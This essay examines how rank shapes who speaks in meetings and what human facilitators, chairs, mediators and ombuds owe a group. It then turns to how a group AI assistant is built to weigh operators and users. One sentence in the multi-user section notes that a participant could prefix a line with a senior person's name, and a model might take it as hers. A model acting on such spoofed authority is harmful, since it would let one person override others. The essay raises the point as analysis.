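# Status hierarchies, conveners and the authority of an AI to equalize voices

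## What does it mean to equalize voices in a group that has ranks?

A group assistant is an AI system that takes part in a meeting or chat with several people at once. Companies already use such systems to take notes, transcribe and summarize, and researchers have started to test ones meant to change how people behave in meetings. Group members usually differ in rank, and the person who brought the assistant in is often one of the senior ones. When the senior people talk and the junior people don't, the assistant could follow the lead of whoever brought it in. It could also try to help the others be heard, which people sometimes call equalizing voices. That phrase covers several aims, which can conflict.

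For example, a director calls a 30-minute meeting to decide whether a product is ready for release and has an AI assistant installed for it. Five people attend, so an equal share of the time would be six minutes each.

| Member | Minutes spoken | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 15 | 2.50 |
| Senior engineer | 8 | 1.33 |
| Designer | 4 | 0.67 |
| Junior engineer | 2 | 0.33 |
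| Analyst | 1 | 0.17 |

The junior engineer has an objection to the release and does not voice it. The analyst has nothing to add.

The director here is the convener, the person who calls the meeting, sets its purpose and usually chairs it. She is also the deployer, the person or organization that installs and configures the assistant. These roles can be separate. For example, an IT department may install one assistant for every meeting in a firm, in which case the director is only the convener. Rank is a formal position that carries authority over others. Status is the respect and presumed competence that group members grant one another, with or without a title. A designer who manages nobody but whose judgment everybody trusts has low rank and high status.

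### What speaking time measures

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is a common way to summarize an imbalance like this one. It is 0 when everyone speaks for the same time and rises as one person takes more of the total, to a maximum of 0.8 for five people. It is calculated by adding up the gaps between every pair of members, then dividing by the number of members times the total time. The director's gaps to the other four are 7, 11, 13 and 14 minutes. The senior engineer's gaps to the three below are 4, 6 and 7, the designer's are 2 and 3, and the gap between the two quietest members is 1. The ten gaps add up to 68, and 68 / (5 × 30) is about 0.45.

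The coefficient doesn't reflect who speaks, so it would still be 0.45 if the junior engineer and the analyst swapped speaking times. Minimizing it can also favor the less useful contribution. Suppose the assistant persuades the director to give up one minute. If the junior engineer uses the minute to raise the objection, the coefficient falls to 0.41. If the analyst uses it without saying anything of substance, the coefficient falls further, to 0.40, so an assistant trying to minimize the coefficient would turn to the analyst first.

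Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, used the Gini coefficient alongside a measure for individuals when they tested an AI agent meant to make meetings more inclusive. They divided each person's speaking time by an equal share, took the logarithm, and measured the result's distance from zero. With natural logarithms, the director in the example scores 0.92, the junior engineer 1.10 and the analyst 1.79. So on this measure, too, the analyst, who had nothing to say, looks like the largest problem, well ahead of the director, who spoke for half the meeting. Houtti and colleagues call the balance of speaking time an imperfect proxy for inclusion, and they used it mainly to check whether people had changed their behavior.

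### Opportunity, airtime and influence

Houtti and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean something closer to an equal opportunity to speak. In an inclusive meeting, by their definition, everyone can participate "in the manner and amount they choose without being impeded by others." The analyst's single minute is not a defect under that definition, but the junior engineer's two minutes may be, depending on why he kept quiet. People stay silent for many reasons, some unrelated to rank.

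Equal airtime, with all five members speaking for about six minutes, is a different and much cruder aim. It can be checked with a stopwatch, which probably explains some of its appeal to people who build meeting software. But reaching it would mean cutting the senior engineer short and getting five more minutes out of the analyst, regardless of what either of them wanted.

Equal influence means that everyone's contribution carries the same weight in the decision to release, as with five votes of equal value. Hardly any firm decides releases this way, and there are reasonable grounds not to, including differences in expertise. Equal influence and equal airtime can each occur without the other. If the example meeting ended with a secret ballot, the analyst and the director would have the same formal weight despite very unequal speaking time, though the director would have had 15 minutes to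 sway the other four voters. A director can also let everyone speak for six minutes each and then do what she had planned.

Of the three, equal opportunity looks the most defensible aim for a group assistant, because it leaves people free to say little. It is also the hardest to observe, because it is not always clear when someone has been "impeded". A director who talks over the junior engineer impedes him. The definition does not settle whether a director who never interrupts anyone and would have welcomed the objection also impedes him if the director's title alone keeps him quiet. Houtti and colleagues acknowledge a related worry about whose idea of inclusive behavior an agent should promote in an organization with a hierarchy. How much weight to give the effect of the director's title depends on how often a title alone keeps people quiet, which sociologists have long studied.

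### How rank and status become unequal talk

The best-known account is status characteristics theory, which Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971) set out in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, a Stanford technical report that became a journal article the following year. They began from earlier field studies with similar results. On the ward rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the administrator participated more than the chief resident, the chief resident more than the other residents, and the most passive resident more than the most aggressive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots influenced group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and also when the task was unrelated to flying (making up a story about an ambiguous picture).

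A status characteristic is any attribute whose different forms people value differently and from which they infer other things about a person. Some are specific, such as reading ability. Others, such as sex, education or military rank, are diffuse, and people draw general conclusions from them about how capable someone is. Rank therefore gives the director authority in a meeting and also leads others to infer that the director is competent.

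The process starts with a visible difference. Job title doesn't distinguish five junior engineers from one another, but it does distinguish them from a director who joins the group. The members want to get the decision right, so they use titles to judge who is likely to be right, even if the titles have nothing to do with the question. Berger and colleagues assume that people treat a status difference as relevant unless they already believe that it isn't, and they call this the burden of proof. As an exception, they note that people do not conclude that a professor plays basketball better than a student, because they already regard academic standing and athletic ability as unrelated. Without such a belief, members come to expect better contributions from the person with the more valued attribute.

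Four kinds of behavior follow from that expectation. Others give the higher-status member more chances to contribute, for instance by asking for their opinion or looking their way. The higher-status member offers more suggestions, and others judge those suggestions more favorably. When two people disagree, the one with lower status is more likely to give way. People also apply the expectation to themselves, so the junior engineer may hold back his objection because he sincerely assumes that the director has thought of it. The status order tends to sustain itself. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, a review of the first decade of work on the theory, cite older field research in which group members rated one another's performances according to past reputation, regardless of objective measurements.

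To test the theory directly, Berger and colleagues recruited 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Each sergeant believed he had an unseen partner, who was either an airman third class (below him) or a captain (above him). The sergeant had to judge whether a pattern of small black and white rectangles contained more black or more white. The researchers chose patterns with no obvious answer. He made a first choice, saw his partner's supposed choice on a panel that the researchers controlled, and then made a final choice. The researchers counted how often sergeants kept their first answer when the partner's answer differed.

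Sergeants who knew only their partner's rank stuck to their answer 81 percent of the time against an airman and 75 percent against a captain. A second group also learned that an airman partner had scored lower than they had on a general army aptitude test, or a captain higher, and the figures were 82 and 74 percent. A third group was also told that people with high scores did better at the task, and the gap widened to 88 against 74 percent. The first gap matters most for meetings because those sergeants knew only rank, but it has the weakest statistical support. On the means and standard deviations that Berger and colleagues report, it is about one and a half standard errors, too small to pass a conventional significance test. The evidence for the other two gaps is much stronger.

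In their 1980 review, Berger and colleagues report that later experiments mostly support the burden-of-proof idea for education, age and race as well as military rank, though some results are mixed. For example, the theory predicts that people combine several attributes into one overall expectation, so a junior engineer with a known record on this exact component would gain some standing. Most experiments support this, but one found that people ignored a person's age once they had better information about ability.

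The review also describes limits to the theory that matter in ordinary workplaces. The theory covers groups with a shared task and some notion of a right answer, and it leaves out joking, hostility and friendship. Status differences from outside also matter less the better the members know one another, so a team that has met weekly for three years should show weaker effects than a room of strangers. But the social psychologist Robert Bales found in the 1950s that groups that start with no status differences develop stable inequalities within a session, so hiding everyone's title would not be enough to make a discussion equal.

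The sergeants had no reason to fear the captain, because the researchers placed the imaginary partner in a distant unit to rule out any command relationship. In a real meeting, the director may write the junior engineer's performance review, which gives the engineer a second reason to stay silent. Researchers study this kind of fear through psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up in a group without being punished or humiliated. Amy Edmondson's 1999 questionnaire, the standard measure, has seven items, which ask, for instance, whether the team holds mistakes against people and whether it is safe to take a risk there. Low expectations and low safety can produce the same two minutes of talk, but they call for different remedies. A junior engineer who doubts his own judgment needs a reason to think his objection is worth something, while one who fears the consequences needs some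 protection.

Kreamer, Rogelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual voices*, combined Edmondson's questionnaire with three months of meeting records for 291 employees of a global technology company. Junior staff who felt safe sent more chat messages during video calls than junior staff who did not. The researchers had expected junior staff who felt unsafe to turn to the chat instead of speaking. A written channel does not seem to make up for a lack of safety, at least when everyone can see who wrote what.

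### What power does to the person who leads

A leader's own state of mind matters, as well as how others treat them. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) tested whether leaders who feel more powerful talk more, and how this affects the team.

Their first study used 106 undergraduates and business students in 20 teams, which played an 80-minute computer simulation of an Everest expedition. Each team had five active members, and the researchers picked one at random as the formal leader. The members held different information about weather, health and supplies, so a team that did not share information would climb badly. The day before, leaders in one condition wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, and about how that experience could guide them in the simulation. Leaders in the other condition did no such exercise. All the leaders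 held the same position in the game, and the exercise was meant to change only how powerful they felt.

Teammates estimated that the high-power leaders, who had done the exercise, talked 32.7 percent of the time and the other leaders 18.7 percent. An equal share among five people would be 20 percent, so leaders who hadn't done the exercise talked about as much as anyone else. Teams with a high-power leader reached 59.0 percent of their goals on average, compared with 76.2 percent for the other teams. Their members also rated the leader as less open to ideas (4.84 compared with 5.37 on a seven-point scale). Tost and colleagues argue that the leader's talking makes the leader seem closed to ideas, so the others hold back what they know and the team does worse.

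The differences are large, but the evidence for the chain is weaker than the evidence for its two ends. Teammates estimated the talk in a survey after the game, and nobody timed it. By then they already knew how the climb had gone, and a team that failed may well remember its leader as overbearing. The confidence interval for the indirect path ran from −22.49 to −0.156, which only just excludes zero.

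Two further studies tested when the effect appears. In one, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery in which some clues were each known to only one member. In some teams, the member who had done the writing exercise wore a name tag reading "LEADER". The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that talkative members made the group less open only if they held the formal role. This fits the argument of Tost and colleagues that domination needs consent, because people let someone with a title keep talking but interrupt someone who merely behaves like a boss. In the other study, the researchers told leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. Those leaders were more open to input, and their teams performed better.

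Francesca Gino co-authored the Everest study, and concerns have been raised about her work. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* reported that a group of her co-authors responded by setting up a project to review the studies she had worked on. In *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project*, Gino declined to take part and objected that the project had no way to check co-authors' claims about who collected which data. This does not show that anything is wrong with the Everest study, but it makes an independent replication more valuable than usual. The study's 20 student teams are also a small sample.

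### Near-equal airtime and unequal influence

One very large data set suggests that senior people speak only slightly more than others in ordinary meetings, although these effects of rank would lead us to expect a larger gap. Read AI's *Power Dynamics in Meetings* covers 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings over 60 days, in more than 30 industries. After the company adjusted for how many of each group attended, managers spoke about 3 percent more than staff who don't manage anyone.

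Read AI sells software that analyzes meetings, and it presents the figure under a heading about AI leveling the playing field. The data cannot show that AI had this effect, because the software was present in every meeting and there is no comparison group. Firms that buy such a tool may also have been more careful about turn-taking to begin with. Read AI concedes that correlation is not causation and that it cannot say which explanation is right. Kreamer and colleagues also used automatic records of real video meetings and found that men at the highest job level spoke the most, but they could not compare people within the same meeting.

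The 3 percent figure is also an average over two broad classes. Read AI sorted users by the job titles they reported, so a vice-president and the leader of a team of two fall in the same class. An average can also hide large differences between meetings. A manager who speaks for 11 of 30 minutes in one five-person meeting and 1 of 30 in the next has taken, on average, exactly an equal share.

Even equal speaking time would be weak evidence of equal influence. Kollock and colleagues (1985), in *Sex and Power in Interaction*, describe a speaking turn as a platform from which a person can pursue a goal or keep someone else from getting a message across, and two turns of the same length can achieve completely different things. The sergeants in the Air Force experiment show this most clearly. The apparatus of Berger and colleagues gave both partners the same number of turns and the same amount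 to say in each, yet the sergeants still gave way to captains more often than to airmen. In the product meeting, the director could cut her 15 minutes to six, let the other four split the rest equally, and use her last ten seconds to say that the release goes ahead on Friday. The Gini coefficient would be zero, but the junior engineer might still have kept his objection to himself.

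## Whom do human facilitators, chairs and mediators serve?

The director can end the discussion in ten seconds because she both runs the meeting and makes the decision. Many organizations separate those two jobs, and the people who only run discussions have written rules about whom they work for. A facilitator guides how a group works without taking part in the substance of its discussion. A chair presides and decides who speaks next. A mediator helps people in a dispute look for an agreement, which any of them can refuse. An organizational ombuds is someone in a company or university whom staff can consult confidentially about problems at work.

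All four have to be impartial under their own rules, but the rules differ in other ways.

| Role | Who appoints them | Whom they owe loyalty | What they may do about unequal power | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Usually a manager, with the group's agreement | The group and whoever hired them | Choose methods that bring out every member's view | Conflicts of interest, personal bias, any switch from process to content |
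| Chair of an assembly | The members, by election | The assembly and its rules | Prefer people who have not spoken, enforce time limits | Their own side in a debate, by leaving the chair to argue it |
| Mediator | The parties, or a court or program | All parties equally | Support free and informed choices, withdraw if they cannot be impartial | Conflicts of interest |
| Organizational ombuds | The organization's leaders | Fair process, and no individual | Advise people privately, report patterns to leaders | Conflicts of interest, and when they are not acting as ombuds |

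The director chairs the meeting, but nobody elected her and she has a stake in the outcome, so she fits none of these descriptions. The assistant she installs is most like a facilitator whom a manager hires for an afternoon.

### A manager pays, but the group is a client too

Under the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), a facilitator's clients are both the group and whoever contracts for the facilitator on its behalf. The code covers one way in which the two can want different things. If the group chooses a different direction from the one it or its representatives intended, the facilitator helps it move forward while "reconciling the original intent with the emergent direction." If the five people in the product meeting realize that they need to discuss a faulty component before a release date, a facilitator would help them do that.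 The code has no rule for what happens if the director then objects.

Several other provisions favor the group. Facilitators must seek the group's conscious agreement to the process and may not impose anything that threatens members' dignity or freedom of choice. They also may not report individual members' opinions or behavior without consent, so a director who pays for a facilitator cannot find out from the facilitator afterwards who opposed the release.

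The International Association of Facilitators expects its members to "elicit and honour the perspectives of all", promote equitable relationships and minimize their own influence on outcomes. These duties can conflict, because bringing out the junior engineer's objection may well change the decision. To reconcile them, the association's code separates process from content. Asking all five people in turn for their concerns is process, while arguing that the junior engineer is right is content. The distinction is blurry in practice, because a facilitator who suspects an objection can choose a process that will bring it out.

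Roger Schwarz, an organizational psychologist whose handbook *The Skilled Facilitator* is widely used, puts the group first more firmly. His chapter *Deciding Whether and How to Work Together* rests on the premise that only the primary client, meaning the group itself and not the manager who makes the first phone call, has the valid information needed to make an agreement with the facilitator. The argument is as much practical as ethical, because if people in the product team keep quiet in front of the director, she is probably the person least able to describe the problem.

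In a passage quoted in *Facilitating learning and change in groups and group sessions*, Schwarz defines facilitation as the work of someone who is acceptable to all members, is neutral on the substance and has no authority over the decision. The director fails at least the last two conditions, and an assistant she installs without asking the others may fail the first. However, a chart by Schwarz (2002), in *Using Facilitative Skills Across Roles*, has a separate category for a "facilitative leader", who is skilled in process but also takes part in the content and the decision. So the director could learn to run a more open meeting without pretending to be neutral.

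Many facilitators work for the same firm as the group and report to a manager there. In *Guidelines for Contracting with Your Manager*, Schwarz advises them to agree with that manager on how they will deal with groups before they take one on. Otherwise, a facilitator could promise a product team confidentiality and then discover that the manager expects a full report.

### The chair as a servant of the members

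Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the parliamentary manual that the US army officer Henry Martyn Robert first published in 1876, the members choose the chair. A member who thinks one of the chair's rulings is wrong can appeal, and if another member seconds the appeal, a majority can overturn the ruling.

In a large assembly, the chair doesn't join the debate while presiding. A chair who wants to argue for one side has to let someone else preside, and normally doesn't return to the chair until the members have dealt with the question. The chair votes only in a ballot or when one vote would affect the result.

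The rules assign the floor without regard to rank. The first person to rise and address the chair usually speaks, but if several people want the floor at about the same time, the member who proposed the motion goes first. After that, people who have not yet spoken on the question go before those who have, and the chair tries to alternate between supporters and opponents. Unless the assembly sets other limits, each member can speak twice a day on a question, for ten minutes each time.

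This is a fairly strong guarantee of an equal opportunity to speak, but only for people who ask. If the junior engineer never raises his hand, a chair can follow every rule and still close the debate without hearing his objection.

The product meeting would not get even this protection. *Robert's Rules* has looser procedures for boards with no more than about a dozen members present. Members can speak any number of times and discuss a subject informally before anyone makes a motion, and the chair can debate and vote like everyone else. This makes sense for a board of equals, where formality would mostly waste time. But in a firm, the chair of a five-person meeting may also decide the other members' promotions, and the small-board rules do nothing to offset that power.

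### Mediators, ombuds and the problem of who pays

Mediators in the United States mostly look to the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three national organizations revised in 2005. The first standard is self-determination, which means that the parties make the decisions. Bruce Meyerson, an Arizona mediator, has compared the wording of the 1994 and 2005 versions. The 1994 version required a voluntary, uncoerced agreement, while the 2005 version also requires each party to make free and informed choices. The addition matters when one party is weaker, because people who don't know their alternatives can sign a bad agreement without being coerced.

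The standards acknowledge that a mediator cannot personally ensure that the parties make free and informed choices. Where appropriate, the mediator should tell them about the importance of consulting other professionals. IMI (2024), a draft code from the International Mediation Institute, keeps self-determination and impartiality as its first two principles and specifies that the parties must have the capacity to decide.

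Under the Idaho State Bar's text of *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), one party may pay the mediator more than the other does, as long as this doesn't make the mediator less impartial. Mediators may not undermine a party's self-determination in order to earn higher fees or satisfy the people who run a mediation program. They must disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw if they cannot be impartial.

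The ombuds has a harder version of the same problem, because the organization pays the entire salary and may be the subject of the complaint. The profession responds by restricting the organization's control over the ombuds. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing rules beside proposed new ones. Under the existing rules, the ombuds works outside the normal reporting lines and reports to the highest authority possible. The ombuds manages the program's budget, chooses its staff, and neither gains nor loses from the outcome of a case. The ombuds also keeps the identity of anyone who seeks help confidential, and can act on a junior employee's concern only with that person's permission or in a way that protects the person's identity.

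The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges US states to put similar rules into law. Its comments add that an ombuds in a dispute with the employer should have a separate lawyer and independent funds to pay for one. According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), the IOA's June 2026 draft would stop an organization from claiming to follow the standards if it leaves out any of them.

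A facilitator whom the director hires for one meeting, or an assistant whose settings she controls, meets hardly any of these conditions. But an ombuds also does less in the meeting itself. Under the standards, ombuds promote fair processes and do not advocate for anyone. An ombuds who learned of the junior engineer's objection could help him work out how to raise it, or could ask the director in general terms whether people feel able to object. But the ombuds would go beyond the role by arguing against the release on his behalf.

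Ombuds disagree about how active their role allows them to be. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Ethical Principles FAQs* (2020) explains that a task force preferred "impartiality" to "neutrality" partly because many practitioners thought "neutrality" sounded too passive for someone who promotes fair process. A comment in the association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) calls the scope of advocacy a "polarizing issue" among members.

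### Can a neutral person correct an imbalance of power?

Mediators argued about this more sharply in 1981, in a single issue of the *Vermont Law Review*. *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981) examines three disputes, including one over converting a Massachusetts power station to coal and one over a water treatment plant near Denver. The mediators helped formulate the settlements as well as negotiate them. Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, concluded that environmental mediators should accept some responsibility for the results. He wanted them to make sure that people with a stake who were not part of the negotiations were adequately represented, and that agreements were as fair and stable as possible and set good precedents.

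His argument depends on how these disputes differ from labor negotiations, where a union and an employer can each protect their own interests and will meet again next year. Here, a river has no representative, future residents cannot attend, and the damage may be permanent. A mediator who cares only about the consent of the people present may therefore help them reach a deal that harms everyone else.

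Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that a mediator who takes on these duties stops being a mediator. The parties tell a mediator things they would not tell each other, such as how much they would really concede, because the mediator has no position on the outcome. Once the mediator has a view of what is fair, each party has to treat the mediator as another negotiator with a separate agenda. It is also unclear whose idea of fairness the mediator would use. Stulberg did want mediators to educate the parties and confront them with the weaknesses of their positions, but he thought the parties would accept that help because the mediator was neutral on the outcome.

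Both arguments have force in the product meeting. Stulberg's defense of neutrality relies on each party's power to refuse, and the junior engineer can't veto the release. The customers who will use the product aren't in the room either, much like Susskind's absent residents. But a director who suspects the facilitator of working against the release will tell the facilitator less and probably won't invite them back. Still, the facilitator can do much of what the junior engineer needs without taking a position on the release. They can ask him to explain a technical risk and make sure the group answers him, without judging whether he is right. The facilitator has to take a side in the dispute over neutrality only when everyone has been heard and the decision still seems unfair to the facilitator.

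Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin questioned whether even that limited neutrality is possible. In *Practice and Paradox* (1991), which drew on interviews with mediators and recordings of their sessions, they found that mediators used "neutrality" to mean both impartiality, the absence of bias, and "equidistance", supporting each side so that neither gained an advantage. The two clash because a mediator has to lean towards one person for a while to support them.

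Cobb and Rifkin also argued that apparently neutral practice favors whoever tells their story first. The first speaker usually describes a wrong, with the other person as the culprit. The second speaker then has to deny the accusation or offer an excuse, and either response keeps the conversation within the first speaker's version of events. A mediator can be polite to both and give them equal time without changing this. In the product meeting, the director might open by explaining that the team has worked hard for this date and only needs to confirm it. The junior engineer then has to justify spoiling everyone's work before he can describe a risk.

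Their analysis shows how this can happen, but not how much it changes outcomes. The person who speaks first in mediation is often the one who brought the complaint, and that person may more often have the stronger case. A better test would randomly assign who speaks first. Business meetings also usually lack an accuser and a culprit. The effect seems plausible there, especially if the boss speaks first, but the 1991 work can't establish it.

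### Supporting everyone in turn

Multipartiality is one reply to Cobb and Rifkin. The facilitator actively supports each party in turn instead of staying equally distant from everyone. The idea has roots in family therapy, where Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy asked therapists to take the side of each family member, one after another, including absent members. Mediators and people who run discussions between social groups on university campuses later adopted versions of it.

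In the product meeting, a multipartial facilitator might first help the director explain what a delay would cost and why it worries her. The facilitator would then help the junior engineer, for instance by asking what test result would satisfy him. He could then more easily describe his objection as a condition for a good release instead of an attack on the plan. The facilitator openly and briefly favors each person in turn, which deals with the paradox Cobb and Rifkin described.

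Critics object that the word can conceal partisanship. If the director and the junior engineer get equal support, the director keeps her initial advantage. Some campus facilitators therefore deliberately challenge the more powerful group's views more than those of others. That may be justified, but it means the facilitator has decided who is powerful and who deserves extra help. A director who noticed that she was getting all the hard questions would have good reason to doubt that the facilitator was on everyone's side.

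Professional guidance hasn't settled this question. In the International Ombuds Association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026), the space for guidance on the rule against advocacy contains only a remark from a drafter, who mentions "some notes on multi-partiality" and hopes someone else could explain the subject better.

Multipartiality seems easiest to defend when the facilitator announces in advance who will get extra help and why. For example, a facilitator might say, "I will call first on people who have not spoken on this question." This rule favors the junior engineer in this meeting, but it would favor the director in a meeting where she had been silent. It resembles the rule in *Robert's Rules* for assigning the floor. A promise to support the less powerful gives the facilitator far more discretion, and nobody else in the room can easily check how they use it.

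### How far a moderator can move a group

This discretion matters because people who run discussions can change what participants think. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested this with 107 students in a Yale political science class. The students discussed their own course requirements in groups of about five and then voted, and the result was binding on the whole class. They didn't know they were part of a study. The researchers randomly varied whether a group's moderator stayed neutral or spoke in favor of one option.

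The first question was whether to write three short papers, or one short paper and one final paper. With neutral moderators, 83 percent voted for the three short papers. When moderators argued for that option, its support rose by 14 of a possible 17 percentage points. When they argued for the final paper, support for it rose by 20.5 points, from 17 to about 37 percent.

In the second vote, on exams, 93.9 percent in the neutral groups wanted a midterm and a non-cumulative final. Moderators who argued for the alternative, a single cumulative exam, cut that support by roughly 20 points. The majority still won in both votes, but a shift of that size would decide the outcome in an evenly split group.

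There were only about twenty groups, and members of a group influence one another, so the evidence is weaker than 107 independent votes would provide. The moderators also gave an argument with their endorsement, so the experiment cannot separate students who deferred to the person in charge from any who were persuaded by a good reason, as discussion is meant to allow. It also tested only moderators who stated their view openly. Spada and Vreeland suggest that later studies could test subtler interventions, such as body language.

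Spada and Vreeland also report evidence from outside the classroom. One of them attended weekly budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators try to influence the outcome by interrupting, shouting, controlling the agenda and even making threats. They cite Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, who analyzed a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe with randomly assigned discussion leaders and found that differences between the leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. But they also cite a study in which neutral moderators made participants more likely to regard the procedure as fair, so removing moderators is probably not the answer.

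Political theorists have written about the same difficulty in public deliberation, where citizens meet to discuss policy. Alfred Moore's article on facilitation, *Following from the Front* (2012), takes its title from the awkward position of someone who has to lead a group so that the group can direct itself. Claudia Landwehr (2014), in a chapter on impartial intermediaries, treats them as important for keeping a discussion inclusive and reasoned. To do this, they need the authority to cut off a member who dominates, and the same authority lets them cut off someone whose view they dislike. In the product meeting, a facilitator who sums up with "so we mostly agree" could suppress the junior engineer's objection more effectively than one who openly supported the release, because nobody would think to argue with a summary.

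### What a facilitator settles with the sponsor

Facilitators deal with many of these problems before the meeting, when they agree on terms with the sponsor, the person who asked for their help. They call this contracting, although it is often just a conversation. Kolb explains in *Initial contracting issues in small group facilitation* that it is necessary because people use the word "facilitate" so loosely that someone hired as a facilitator may find that the group also expects a leader, a mediator or an instructor.

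A facilitator working with the director would first want to know who makes the decision. If she will decide and the other four only advise, the facilitator should get her to tell them so at the start. Otherwise, a careful round of opinions would make them think they were voting. The facilitator also needs to know whether the release date is really open. If she has already promised it to a customer, a meeting about how to reduce the risks would be more honest.

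The facilitator and the director next need to agree on what the facilitator may do to her, because asking her on Monday for permission to interrupt is much easier than interrupting her on Tuesday without it. They could agree that she will speak last, that each person will name one risk before anyone discusses the date, and that the facilitator will stop anyone who talks for more than three minutes at a time. She might reasonably refuse some of this. For example, she may need to open the meeting because only she knows what the customer expects. The facilitator could then ask her to present the facts first and keep her preference until the end.

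The facilitator should be equally clear about their own role. A facilitator who used to be an engineer may know something about the faulty component. Under the International Association of Facilitators code, they can offer knowledge that the group needs and cannot otherwise get, but only after explaining that they are changing roles. They must disclose any stake in the release, such as a bonus or a friendship with the senior engineer, before they accept the job.

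Then the other four need a chance to accept or change the terms. Asking them in front of the director is a poor test, because the junior engineer is no more likely to object to her plan for the meeting than to her plan for the product. Short private conversations beforehand work better, and he might mention the component in one of them. The facilitator would then know about the objection but not be free to reveal it. The facilitator could ask him whether he wants to raise it himself or would allow the topic on the agenda without his name. Before he agrees, he should know that in a team of five the director may still guess who raised it.

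The facilitator and the director need to agree on what the director will hear afterwards. She can have the decisions and the list of risks, but not an account of who said what unless the people concerned consent. If she insists on names, the facilitator can turn down the job.

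## Whom is a group AI assistant built to obey?

A human facilitator can negotiate with the director or turn the job down. An AI assistant starts with terms already set by others, including the company that trained its language model, the firm that built the product and whoever configured it for the meeting. Many of these terms were set on the assumption that the assistant would be talking to one person.

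### Five people in a slot for one

Language models learn to hold conversations from many examples. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that each example usually has one slot for the application's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant's reply. Developers then often refine the model by asking people which of two replies they prefer and training a second model to predict those choices with a single score. Because the score represents what one person, or an average of many people, would prefer, it cannot show that a reply suits the director but harms the junior engineer.

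When several people talk to such a model, the software typically writes each speaker's name in front of their words and puts everything into the user's slot. The model has no separate record of who is speaking, what each person may see or whose instructions count, so it has to infer all this from the text. If the junior engineer typed a line that began with the director's name, the model might not be able to tell that the director hadn't written it.

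Yang and colleagues also warn that a model without a rule for conflicts may favor assertive wording or whoever appears most often, though they did not measure this risk separately. The director talks for half of the product meeting, so she would supply about half of the transcript.

One experiment measured how much harder a task becomes when several people take part. Four models had to schedule meetings, first by talking to several simulated participants and then to one organizer who had everyone's calendar. The constraints were the same in both versions, but success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher with a single organizer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0 to 94.4 percent when participants gave their availability at the start. Part of the gap may come from the work of collecting answers from several people. The experiment can't show how much a separate slot for each person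 would help, because none of the interfaces offered one.

### Anthropic's rules for operators and users

*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Of the three types of principal, Anthropic normally gets the most trust, followed by operators and then users. Operators are the companies and individuals that build on Claude, and they usually give it standing instructions in a "system prompt" that users may not see. Users are the people who talk to Claude.

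Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted manager or employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. It should follow an operator's unusual or restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

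A person's role in the conversation determines whether they count as an operator or a user. If the director writes "keep the discussion to the release date" in the system prompt, she is acting as an operator. If she says the same thing during the meeting, she is a user, like the junior engineer, and her job title doesn't change this by itself.

The constitution's section on the three types of principals has no rule for two users who disagree. But operators can give a user as much trust as an operator has, or tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupations. The director could therefore configure the assistant to follow her whenever people disagree, or to give all five people the same standing. Claude should probably follow either instruction, because each has a plausible business reason.

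Some people in a conversation may not be principals. In Anthropic's example of Claude translating for someone, only the person who asked for the translation is a principal. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards the other person, but in a negotiation it should not represent their interests. If the director brings her own assistant to the product meeting instead of installing one for the team, the other four might be closer to the people on the other side of a negotiation than to users.

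Some user protections apply whatever an operator says. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should not deceive or manipulate them in ways that damage their interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help with clearly illegal acts against them, such as unauthorized data collection. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it should ignore instructions to demean users.

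These protections would help the junior engineer if the director told the assistant to promise him confidentiality and then forward his messages to her, but they do not entitle him to have his objection raised. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them, and merely keeping to the director's agenda seems to be a permitted limit.

### OpenAI's chain of command

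OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and published a new edition on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within what developers allow. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

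An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describes that chain in detail. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines are at the bottom, and the context alone can override them. A higher-level instruction overrides a conflicting lower-level one. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier.

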